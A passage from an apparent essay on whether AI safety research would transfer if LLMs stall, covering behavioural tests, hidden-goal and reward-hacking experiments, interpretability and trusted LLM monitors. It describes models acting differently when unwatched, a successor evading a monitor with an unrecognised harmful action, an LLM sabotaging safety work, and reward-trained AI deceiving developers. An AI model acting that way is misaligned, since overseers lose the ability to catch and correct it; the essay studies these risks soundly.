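A year later, Armstrong's signs are mixed. His view that progress was slow outside coding now looks wrong. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed FrontierMath's hardest set, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster within a few months of his post. Revenue has also grown enormously. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annual revenue run rate had topped $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*).

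There may still be a bubble. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that software releases have risen far less than coding activity, and lenders have become more nervous about some AI companies. But it is now much harder to argue that a bubble would prove LLMs had stopped improving.

The boom has not ended, so Armstrong's forecast about public trust is untested. In the discussion of his post, Nesov suggested that if the boom did end, a company such as Google could survive and pick up the failed companies' researchers and half-finished data centres. He thought $40 to 80 billion a year in revenue could pay for 2 to 4 gigawatts of training power by 2030, and the same amount again for serving users. This would be awkward for safety if Armstrong is right, because the public would have stopped listening to warnings about AGI while at least one company kept building larger models.

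### Whether safety research would carry over

If LLMs stall, much of today's safety research might turn out to be about the wrong kind of system. Fowler complained in 2024 that researchers were fixing contemporary models with little reason to think their methods would extend to more powerful ones. Whether a method carries over depends on what it is and on how much the systems that replace LLMs differ from them.

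Tests of behaviour are the easiest to reuse. An evaluator gives a system a task and watches what it does, so the system's internal design hardly matters. A test of whether a model helps with a cyberattack, or behaves differently when it appears that nobody is watching, would work on any system that can take instructions and act. The software for running these tests could be reused too.

Researchers could also repeat many experiments on a new kind of system. In one kind of experiment, a team trains a model to have a hidden goal, and a second team tries to discover it. In another, a team trains a model on tasks whose scoring it can cheat, then checks whether it becomes dishonest in other situations. The results might differ, but researchers would already know which questions to ask and how to set up the experiments. They would only need a way to train the new system.

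Methods for looking inside networks are less certain to transfer. In many of them, researchers break a network's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once, and work out what each one represents. This may also work on other systems, because any general system needs only a little of its knowledge for a given task. Different systems trained on the same world may also represent it in similar ways. If so, researchers might be able to translate a new system's internal states into those of an LLM they already understand.

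Reading a model's written reasoning would transfer worst to other kinds of AI. LLMs often work out a plan in words before they act, which gives people a chance to catch a bad one. A planner that compares predicted states of the world, as LeCun's designs do, might never write anything down. Even a test that can be run on a different kind of system can mislead. If a questionnaire reliably identifies LLMs that flatter their users, another system could give the same answers and behave quite differently.

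LLMs could also help indirectly, as overseers. A developer could have a trusted LLM check each of a new system's actions before it takes effect. If the LLM caught 90% of harmful actions, and its mistakes were independent, three harmful actions in a row would get past it only once in a thousand times. But if the new system found one kind of harmful action that the LLM never recognised, it could repeat that action without being caught. LLMs will probably also help to design their successors, so an LLM with bad goals could sabotage the safety work or pass those goals on. Making LLMs trustworthy would then matter even if they never became AGI, though it could also make them more useful for building their successors, and so make the danger arrive sooner.

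Byrnes doubts that much of this would help with the system he expects. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he accepts that the generally decent behaviour of models like Claude is some reason to feel good about current LLMs. But he thinks this decency comes largely from imitating people and is already becoming less reliable as developers add more reinforcement learning. If developers trained a successor purely on rewards for being helpful, it would learn to seem helpful and would deceive them whenever that brought more reward.

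People are an obvious counterexample, since they learn from rewards and are often kind. Byrnes answers that evolution tried an enormous number of reward systems and kept ones that made kindness worthwhile in our ancestors' groups. AI developers could search in the same way, but training a large system for every trial would be extremely expensive. A reward system that worked in testing might also fail once the AI had far more power than anything in the test.

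So Byrnes could accept that the tests transfer and still think they would mostly reveal problems. Knowing that a system is deceptive isn't enough to build an honest one. He treats whether LLMs could discover the missing solution as a separate debate. He does want LLMs to be wise and well behaved, because people will invent superintelligence in a world full of them.

His objection matters less for some successors than for others. A system like Google's Hope should keep much of what makes pretraining relatively safe, because it would still learn to predict text. An LLM with a separate planner might keep some of it. An agent that learned from rewards alone would keep almost none, and very few people are preparing for one. When LeCun published a design for human-level AI in 2022, Byrnes argued in a reply that it had an unsolved alignment problem. In late 2025 he said he was arguably the only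 person in the world working on that problem, and that LeCun's group had shown no interest in helping.
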